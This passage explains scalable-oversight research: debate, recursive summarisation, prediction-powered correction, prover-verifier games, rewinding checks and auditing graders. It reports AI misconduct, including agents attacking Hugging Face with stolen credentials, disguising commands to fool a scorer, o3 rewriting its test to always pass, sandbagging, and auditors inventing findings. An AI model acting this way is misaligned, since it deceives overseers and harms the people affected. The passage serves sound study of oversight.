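Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version without trusted reviewers, in which every flagged answer received a low reward. It did about as well, so these experiments don't show that the expert reviews were necessary. The experiments also didn't measure whether punishing honest answers that were flagged made the policy worse in other ways.

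The test was artificial too, because every comparison paired a lie with a truthful answer and a reader could always identify the lie from the conversation. Detecting hidden motives may be harder. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that detectors improved with model capability when researchers prompted models to lie, but that detectors based on activations did much worse on models trained to deceive. Anthropic also points out that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false.

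### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Routing leaves the model's confident mistakes in place. If a developer only needs an average, such as the share of a policy's answers that are acceptable, people can correct for these mistakes without finding each one. They label a random sample, and the developer measures how far the model's labels differ from theirs. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, calculate the corrected average as

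$$\text{corrected average}=A-(B-C).$$

Here $A$ is the model's pass rate on $n$ outputs that no person has labelled. On a separate set of $m$ outputs that both people and the model have labelled, $B$ is the model's pass rate and $C$ is the human one, so the bracket measures how much higher the model's pass rate was than the human one.

Suppose a model passes 78% of 10,000 answers. People and the model then both judge another 200 answers chosen at random. The model passes 12 that people fail, and fails 4 that people pass. Its pass rate is therefore too high by $(12-4)/200$, or 4 percentage points, and the corrected pass rate is 74%.

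The uncertainty of this estimate comes from

$$\text{variance}=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{d-b^2}{m},$$

where $p$ is the model's pass rate, $d$ the share of outputs on which it disagrees with people, and $b$ its average error. In the example, $d$ is 0.08 and $b$ is 0.04, which gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. With the 200 human labels alone it would be 3.1 points, and people would have to label about 470 answers to match the corrected estimate.

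The human effort saved depends on how well the model agrees with people. If the model had wrongly passed 24 answers and wrongly failed 16, the correction would still be 4 points, but the standard error would be 3.2 points. The developer would then have got a slightly more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying both of the model's pass rates, $A$ and $B$, by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The right weight makes the estimate at least as precise as the human sample alone, but no weight can make a poor grader informative. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a small improvement on a set of comparisons where the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

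Very small samples can also make the correction unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels, citing evidence that with very few labels the method can do worse than human labels alone. A developer may also want to use some of the labels to improve the grader. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) works out how to divide them between training the grader and measuring its error. No label is used for both, because a grader would look too accurate on examples it had learned from.

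The correction doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong, so it is of limited use as a reward. Subtracting 4 points from every reward would change nothing, because the update uses only each reward's difference from the average. Ding and colleagues used a related method to adjust the AI labels in their training data. This made little difference on average, but it helped the people whose preferences the policy predicted worst.

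The sample also has to be random, so a developer can't simply reuse the labels from routing. In the fact-checking study, people labelled the 280 sentences that were hardest for the model. The model was wrong on 39.5% of those but only 12.3% of all the sentences, so treating the 280 as typical would overstate its error rate. A developer who routes cases also needs human labels on some cases that the model was confident about.

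Even a random sample can miss a rare fault. If a grader wrongly passes one answer in a thousand, a sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of including none of these errors. Correcting the grader's average with human verdicts also treats those verdicts as the truth, so any mistake that people share with the model remains in the corrected average. People also have to label new samples during training, because the grader's average error can change as the policy learns.

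## Breaking a judgement into sub-questions or opposing arguments

A person needs about twelve hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it. At that rate, a developer can't collect enough labels to train a reward model, even if people judge only a small share of the cases, so each judgement has to be made smaller. One way is to have models answer or summarise the parts, so that a person judges a single short step. Another is to have two models argue about an answer, so that the person only has to settle the point where the models disagree.

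### Building on answers to the parts

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a research report on climate change interventions. Few people could judge the whole report quickly. But the report depends on smaller questions, such as which interventions look most promising, and these depend on still smaller ones, such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. A person who already has good answers to the smaller questions can judge the report much faster.

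Two proposals from 2018 turn this into a training method. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, the current model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The result should be better than the model's own attempt, so it is used to train the next model, which can help with harder questions. In *recursive reward modelling*, models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate outputs on a harder one. Those evaluations are used to train a new reward model, whose scores are used to train a model that helps people evaluate the next task.

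Both methods need tasks that people can split into fairly independent parts. Wu and colleagues considered it an open question how many real tasks are like this.

### Summarising whole books

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried the approach on books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Their model, GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it couldn't read a whole book either. A simple program did the splitting:

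1. The program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarises each one.
2. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This leaves about 20 summaries.
3. The program keeps joining summaries, now up to eight at a time, until a single summary covers the whole book. This usually takes two more rounds.

At each step the model also receives summaries of earlier parts of the story. It first learned to imitate summaries raters had written, and was then trained with RLHF as in the study by Stiennon and colleagues.

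Raters saw only the text the model had to summarise at that step, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a group of summaries higher up. They judged the new summary against this text and did not need to read the book. Reading and summarising a full book took them more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one step. In the time it took to produce 100,000 single-step labels, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books. The saving in time would probably be smaller for comparisons, because a rater who has read a book once can compare many summaries of it.

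The study also tested whether raters' time was better spent writing summaries or comparing them. For a passage at the lowest level, reading took 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took 4 and comparing two summaries took 1.5. Raters usually made three comparisons per passage, which divided the reading time among them, and in practice each comparison took 1.8 minutes. A written summary took 6.5 minutes, including reading. The hours below are calculated from these times.

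| Training data for a 6-billion-parameter model | Hours of human work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | 1,083 | |
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | 692 | About as good as 10,000 written summaries |
| 20,000 written summaries | 2,167 | |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 | Clearly better than 20,000 written summaries |

So the model did at least as well with comparisons, using about 36% less human time. A written summary contains far more information than a comparison, but after the first 5,000 to 10,000 summaries, giving the model more to imitate brought little improvement.

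To test the finished model, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. At 12 hours a book, this took at least 960 hours. The readers gave a score of 6 out of 7 to over 5% of the best model's summaries and 5 out of 7 to over 15%. Human summaries also received these scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

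A model trained on labels from only a small part of the tree of summaries, the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. Current models can read a whole novel at once and no longer need the tree, but a human rater still needs twelve hours to read the novel.

### How errors build up towards the top

A detail from the middle of a book has to be kept through about four rounds of summarising to reach the final summary. If each round keeps an important detail, say, 90% of the time, the final summary includes it only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the time. Readers gave whole-book summaries lower marks than any single step, as this would suggest.

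Some mistakes start in the lowest-level summaries because the model sees too little of the story. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The model summarised this as a marriage proposal, although the wider chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. A rater at the next level, who judges only against the summaries below, would have no reason to mark down a summary that repeated the mistake. The summaries can also lose information that doesn't look important in any single passage, such as a clue in a mystery or small signs of growing resentment.

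Errors also make the labels worse. Raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so labels near the top were noisier. Further training on all levels made the largest model worse, for reasons Wu and colleagues could not identify.

The researchers would have preferred raters to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as a guide and consulting the original where these seemed confused. This would catch more errors, but each label would take longer. They chose the simpler version partly because their models couldn't take in enough text. The tree of summaries still makes mistakes easier to trace, since a person who doubts a statement can follow it down to the passage it came from.

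### Steering a large task through small choices

Breaking up the judgement can also help before a model starts work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who ask a model to build a website but can't write a professional specification or check a large program. Their system turns a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of decisions. At each decision, the user picks or ranks a few options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". The system records each preference and revises the remaining questions, then writes the specification at the end.

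Zhou and colleagues wrote detailed specifications for 37 sites, based on real websites, to represent what the user wanted. The score is the share of requirements in these specifications that a model judged the system's own specification to meet.

| Model writing the specification | No conversation | Free conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
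| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini and compares the tree to free conversation with the user, which had made the specification worse than no conversation. Compared with no conversation, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude.

A model simulated the users in these tests and could see the full specification, so it may have answered more consistently than a real person would. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the scores again rose as they answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues did not report how much human time the method takes or saves.

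They also trained the model that asks the questions, using the users' answers as labels. Users give these answers anyway, so the labels need no extra work. The model's reward fell as the share of questions answered "don't care" rose. The average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, or to 0.559 with an added reward based on the true specification, but the trained model also needed fewer questions. As with the book summaries, an early error can spread, because the system bases later questions on preferences it may have misunderstood.

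### Letting an opponent choose what to check

When a task is broken into parts, a person or model has to judge every part. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, an opposing model chooses what the judge examines. If one model claims that a character in *Pride and Prejudice* received a proposal of marriage, its opponent can quote the lines showing that the character was asked to dance, and the judge has to read only those lines. The judge's verdict can then serve as the training label for the original answer.

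The judge can be a weaker model or a person, much like a rater who uses a critic. Debate can fail if a dishonest debater makes an argument so complicated that the honest one can't point to the flaw.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models read a science-fiction story and debate a question about it, each arguing for a different answer. The judge could not read the story, only a debate transcript of at most 900 words, in which a program had marked the genuine quotations from the story. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, the wrong one half of the time, while the judge asks questions.

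| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Judge reads the story | 89% or more | 92.5% |

Human judges with a debate therefore did nearly as well as people who had read a story several times as long as the transcript. This directly supports the efficiency argument, although the judges relied on the program to check that quotations were real. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where a persuasive model can argue just as easily for the wrong answer.

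### The trouble with hearing one side

In consultancies with people, many of the judge's errors come from the consultant obscuring relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). People are also poor at recognising false arguments unaided. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded unsure people of false claims as easily as of true ones. False claims were less persuasive when people were confident of the truth, but people began with at least 90% confidence on only 21% of questions. Of those confident answers, 45% were wrong, so people were both confident and correct on only about 12% of questions.

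*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in model judges. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge was just as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. Training on those verdicts would reinforce whatever the consultant already believed. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also accepted right ones slightly less often.

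Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, code and logic, and it beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers assigned the answers to be defended. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when only the debaters could read the relevant article, but letting the judge read the article worked at least as well. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was only slightly better than the judge alone, or no better. Some of the benefit in Khan and colleagues' study therefore probably came from giving the judge the right quotations. This is useful when people have no time to read, but it doesn't show that debate helps a judge reason better.

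### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the harder case where the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it. A second copy of the model acts as a critic, which can agree or disagree. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the one-sided version used for comparison, the judge hears only the proposer. The proposer still chooses its own answer, so this version isn't weakened by an instruction to defend a wrong one.

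The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Programs can check both, so Elasky and colleagues knew which verdicts were right. They measured the judge by its macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, $FP$ the times it gave the verdict wrongly, and $FN$ the times it should have given the verdict but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values.

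Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves everything is 70% accurate, but its $F_1$ is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.41. A judge that catches half of the 30 wrong answers and rejects 10 right ones is 75% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.69. Macro-F1 gives much more credit than accuracy does for spotting wrong answers, which a judge must do to be useful in training.

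Gains in the table are in percentage points of macro-F1. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had checked the answer itself, first in the one-sided version and then in the debate.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from full debate over one-sided argument | Gain from one critique over the answer alone | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 18.5 | 99%, 98% |
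| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 17.7 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 14.0 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −1.6 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 2.3 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no statistically significant difference in the last two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

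Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the critic's objection, for example by working through a suggested counterexample. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it.

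The models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so this advantage wasn't enough for debate to work. Because both conditions held or failed together in every pairing, the experiment can't show whether either alone would have been enough. With only five pairings, the explanation is still a hypothesis, but a developer can test both conditions on a sample of problems with known answers before paying for a large number of debates.

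Where debate helped, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right answers would be, since Egashira and colleagues found that consistent false positives did far more damage than consistent false negatives.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and in the three successful pairings the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without them. Hearing a second proposer defend its own answer was not a substitute for the critic. A developer can therefore collect one answer and one independent critique, and skip the rest of the debate. A human judge would also have much less to read, although Elasky and colleagues tested only model judges.

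A better judge benefits less from having a critic. When the larger Qwen model judged the transcripts from the first pairing, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for one-sided argument but stayed at about 0.84 for debate, so debate's advantage shrank to 3.3 points.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusts the critic could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's verdicts as labels. The judge matters if training might teach the critic to mislead, but the study did not train any models, so it can't show whether debate would keep working once a model had learned to win.

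These results are more encouraging than those of Kenton and colleagues, whose judges could also see the problem on most tasks. The reason may be that newer models are better at checking an objection. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges had learned to answer questions but had little practice at weighing arguments. However, the two studies also used different formats, since Kenton and colleagues had a debater defend each of two given answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether better models explain the difference.

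### How far behind can the judge be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the ability of both sides. They treated debate and three other tests as games between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each model a separate chess-style rating for each role. They compared these with general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In debates on most of the question sets, more capable models made better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting their side accepted. This is a good sign for debate because it suggests that improving the judge helps, even when the debaters get stronger too. In a game where one model hid malicious code and another looked for it, greater ability helped the model hiding the code more than the one looking for it.

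From the fitted trends, Engels and colleagues calculated how often a trusted model could successfully oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher, possibly through a chain of models of increasing ability. On a chess-style scale, a 400-point lead means winning 91% of the time. They found that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games. The debate result is hardly better than guessing, although Elasky and colleagues describe debate as having the highest success rate of the four. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

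The researchers extrapolated this estimate from games in which they told models to deceive, and they did not train a chain of overseers. The estimate still suggests that debate will help most when the judge is only moderately weaker than the debaters, or is capable but short of time.

### Training answers to be easy to check

A developer can also make each judgement quicker by training the policy to write answers that are easier to verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with three kinds of model:

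1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover solved more problems. Although the training had used only a small model as the checker, people with little time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, so the same amount of rating time produced better labels.

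However, their accuracy fell on the sneaky prover's solutions. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, training against a checker can produce errors that people miss. A developer would use only the helpful prover, but its solutions will stay easier to judge only if later training doesn't make them more like the sneaky prover's.

### Checking a small sample by rewinding the model

Debate relies on at least one of the two models to argue for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that needs only one model and doesn't require it to be honest. In this protocol, the developer can save the model's state and later restore it, so that the model has no memory of what happened in between.

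Their example is a model that works out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. Suppose that a fixed procedure asks 10,000 small questions about the records, each of which a person could answer in two minutes, and a program combines the answers into a verdict. Answering all of them would take a person 333 hours. Under the protocol, the work goes as follows:

1. The model carries out the procedure and commits itself to a complete record of its answers and calculations.
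2. A checking program saves the model's state at this point.
3. The program asks what the record contains at a few randomly chosen places and restores the saved state before every question. The model can't adjust one reply to fit another, because it never knows what else the program has asked.
4. The program uses the replies to check the calculations, and a person checks a few of the small answers.

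The saving depends on the verdict being *robust*, which means that it stays the same even if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the small answers change. If the model's verdict is wrong but its calculations are right, more than that fraction of its answers must be wrong. The chance that a person checks $t$ random answers and finds no mistake is then less than

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 30%, nine checks are enough to catch a wrong verdict at least 95% of the time, and they take 18 minutes. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, it takes 299 checks, or about ten hours. The number of checks doesn't grow with the number of questions, so the saving is larger for longer procedures.

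Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier in place of the person. The classifier guessed the digit from six visible pixels, and the procedure took a majority vote over many guesses. The median number of guesses that the checking program had to verify stayed between 74 and 80, even when the procedure used 67 million guesses. The program had to check more than nine because Guan and colleagues aimed for an error rate of about one in a trillion.

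The test shows that the protocol runs, but not that it would save human work on a realistic task. The researchers chose images on which the vote was robust, and point out that the checker could have estimated the majority without the model by sampling guesses. The protocol is meant for procedures in which later questions depend on earlier answers. It also needs a procedure that a program can follow exactly, and nobody has one for judging a short story or a research plan.

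The guarantee fails if the model can leave notes somewhere that the reset doesn't reach, such as an outside server. Many important judgements also aren't robust. If only one email among the company's records proves that it broke the law, one wrong answer out of 10,000 can reverse the verdict, and a person would have to check every answer to be sure of finding the mistake.

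## Checking the model that does the supervising

Under the rewinding protocol, a person can expose a wrong verdict by checking a few of the small answers behind it. A developer can test a grader in much the same way, by having people judge some of the outputs it has labelled. This checking uses part of the time the grader saved. The time needed depends on how rare and serious the grader's mistakes are, and on whether people can recognise them.

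### Re-judging a random sample

If experts re-judge 300 of the grader's labels, picked at random, and agree with every one, the grader may still make mistakes that the sample missed. A grader that was wrong on 1% of labels would show no mistakes in a sample of 300 only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of the time, so the experts can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample of $n$ labels contains no mistakes, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$. One mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

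| Error rate to rule out | Labels to re-judge, if none is wrong | Hours at 25 an hour | Hours at three hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 12 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 120 | 9,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,200 | 90,000 |

One check takes 12 hours, whereas labelling R1-Zero's rollouts by hand would take 213,000. But a check covers only the outputs that the policy is producing at the time, and Egashira and colleagues showed that a grader's accuracy can collapse later in training. Repeating the check every 100 updates would mean 104 checks over R1-Zero's 10,400 updates, which would take about 1,250 hours, still only 0.6% of the time for direct labelling.

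Checking takes more human time when rare mistakes can do serious damage. If even one wrong label in 10,000 could be that harmful, for instance by rewarding code that deletes a user's files, each check needs 30,000 labels. The 104 checks would then take about 125,000 hours, more than half the time needed to label everything by hand.

A grader can also have a low overall error rate while missing many of the bad outputs. If 2% of outputs are bad, a grader that approves half of them and gets everything else right has an error rate of 1%. To find out how many bad outputs it approves, experts need a sample that contains more of them.

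The $3/n$ limit also assumes that experts notice every mistake. If they notice only a share $s$ of them, the limit becomes $3/(ns)$. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters approved 47.9% of the wrong programs that the trained model wrote. If checkers missed that many, the limit for 300 labels would rise from 1% to 1.9%. If every checker misses some kind of mistake, $s$ is zero for that kind, and a sample in which they find no mistakes provides no evidence about it, however large the sample is.

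There may not be enough experts anyway. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the people who examine whole models for hidden faults vary in skill, and that recruiting enough of them for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. It proposes running many AI auditors in parallel, but somebody then has to check those AI auditors.

### Planting flaws

A developer who needs more bad outputs for a test can have people insert flaws into existing outputs, as OpenAI did to train CriticGPT. The altered version is almost certainly worse than the original, so a good grader should prefer the original, and nobody has to know how good the original was.

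Testing whether a grader catches rare mistakes takes much less work if the mistakes are planted. A grader that catches all 300 planted flaws in a test probably misses fewer than 1% of similar flaws. If such flaws occur naturally in one output in 10,000, experts would have to read about 3 million random outputs to find 300.

It is difficult to make the planted flaws resemble the ones that matter. Leike warns that the choice of flaws greatly affects the result and that natural-looking ones are hard to produce. He suggests training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. That should help, although a model can't deliberately plant a flaw that it doesn't recognise as one.

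Models have become very good at finding known errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automated checkers on papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models caught five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in papers with a single error. The lowest price for catching half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

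The researchers sorted errors by a classification they had drawn up, so the 99% may not apply to kinds of error they didn't think to include. The figure also excludes false alarms, which they measured with an earlier model.

Tests and training therefore both need clean cases as well as flawed ones. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models that had a behaviour planted in their instructions. When the reward depended on how alarming the findings were, or on a simple pass or fail, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established.

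Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training cases had nothing planted. Claude Haiku 4.5 trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, and raised almost no false alarms. Its skill also carried over to models that had acquired their hidden behaviour through further training, so practice on planted flaws can help with other kinds of flaws too.

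Flaws that somebody has tried to hide are harder to find. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) used a test that shows the checker a research project's code, either in its original form or subtly sabotaged. People struggle to tell the two apart. Debate gave little or no improvement over a single model judge.

Yudelson and colleagues had more success with a swarm of agents that each looked for one specific kind of sabotage. This raised the chance of ranking a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an unsabotaged one by about 9 percentage points, but the gain could have been due to chance.

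### Where sandwiching stops

Sandwiching tests a whole method of supervision, including the people who use it. Developers can keep using sandwiching when expert time is scarce, because experts can still work out the right answer if someone pays for their hours. It stops working when no expert can give better labels than the method being tested, which Leike expects to happen eventually.

Sometimes a developer can instead see what happens, for example by running a program. But as Leike points out, nobody wants to find out this way whether an agent's actions would harm someone. The developer then has to assume that a method that worked on easier tasks will also work on harder ones. That assumption could be wrong because harder tasks involve new kinds of mistakes, or because a deceptive model can tell which of its answers people can check.

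A good sandwiching result may also not hold after the model is trained on human verdicts. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment questioned a chatbot that had not been trained on their verdicts. A model rewarded based on those verdicts could learn what the participants overlook.

### Reading the records of 1,300 agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

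Semafor compared the amount of text in the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. Reading it at 12 hours a novel would take one person 60 years of full-time work and cost $3.6 million at $30 an hour. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on analysing the more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

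This analysis was difficult to check because it ran to well over a thousand pages and the snippets it quoted made little sense without a lot of context. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators didn't realise for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. METR expects other errors remain, and thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. But people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

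Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how well models do this kind of reading in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They used an earlier METR collection of agent transcripts in which human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour. The strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a high score, when set to falsely flag 5% of the honest transcripts. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that measured its performance so that it would always pass, and every auditor recognised this as cheating.

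The best auditors also caught about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of those cases were artificial, because researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from its recorded reasoning. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and an AI auditor catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 80 transcripts with sandbagging and 495 without. People then have 575 transcripts to read instead of 10,000, but they never see the other 20 cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where people need to catch nearly every case.

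To estimate how common it is, a developer can correct the share of flagged transcripts for the auditor's mistakes:

$$\text{share that misbehaved}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{t-f}$$

Here $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $t$ is the share of real cases that the auditor catches. In the example this gives $(5.75-5)/(80-5)$, which is the correct 1%. But when misbehaviour is this rare, the estimate is very sensitive to $f$. If the developer believed that $f$ was 4.5%, they would estimate a share of 1.7% from the same 575 flags. Measuring $f$ to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 transcripts that people know to be honest, so even with this use of an auditor, people may still have to read a lot.

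An auditor also needs records that the agents haven't falsified. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised, though only in small and obvious experiments. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and some looked for ways to fool it.

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) studied when random audits can deter misconduct. Audits can be rare if the penalty is large enough. If cheating earns one extra point and an auditor catches one case in a thousand, any penalty above 1,000 points makes cheating unprofitable on average. But this works only if the evidence survives and agents can't learn in advance which cases the auditor will examine. If agents can erase the evidence, Gans and Holden recommend making concealment harder or reducing what agents gain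 from cheating, for instance by giving them credit for stopping. They also find that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden, so finding no violations in a sample may become less reassuring.

### When the checker is a model too

One objection to using models to check other models is that it is circular. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. People trust the trained model because they trust the assistant that helped supervise it, but nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant. The argument is like a proof by induction without a starting case, which fails even though each step follows from the one before.

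When people can judge outputs given enough time, experts' verdicts on a sample provide some initial evidence of whether the supervising model is reliable. The objection is much stronger for outputs that nobody can judge, and for mistakes that the experts share with the models.

Mistakes that models share are hard to catch because people usually discover a mistake when two judgements disagree. If a policy and its grader both miss the same kind of error, the grader gives the policy's flawed answer full marks. A second grader that also misses the error will confirm the label, so the developer sees a high rate of agreement despite the error.

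Take two graders that each miss a share $m$ of serious flaws. The share that both miss is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If each grader misses 5% and the misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both. But according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading models may provide only about two independent votes. Nine equally correlated votes are worth $9/(1+8\rho)$ independent ones, which puts $\rho$ at about 0.44. With misses that strongly correlated, 2.3% of the flaws get past both graders. The second grader then catches about half of what the first one missed, while an independent grader would catch 95%.

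METR had a problem of this kind when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts, some of which Sol had produced. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had another analysis agent review the case, and that agent replied that the first may have *overstated* the concern, partly because other agents in the attack had approved the change. METR found no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

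#### Starting from a weaker model

People could start with a model that they can check thoroughly, or one that is too weak to deceive them. That model would help supervise a somewhat stronger one, which would help supervise the next. Leike's plan is to align an AI that is only slightly better at research than people, and then have it work on aligning its successors.

A weaker supervisor may be easier to trust, but it also misses more. Burns and colleagues got poor results on chatbot preferences. Leike takes this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will stop working well once models surpass their human raters, though he cautions that people differ from small models. Engels and colleagues' estimates for overseeing a much stronger model are also discouraging.

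#### Is judging easier than doing?

Leike also argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. If so, a person judging a model's work, and an assistant helping with the judging, would both have an easier task than the model. People could therefore supervise the assistant more easily than the original model.

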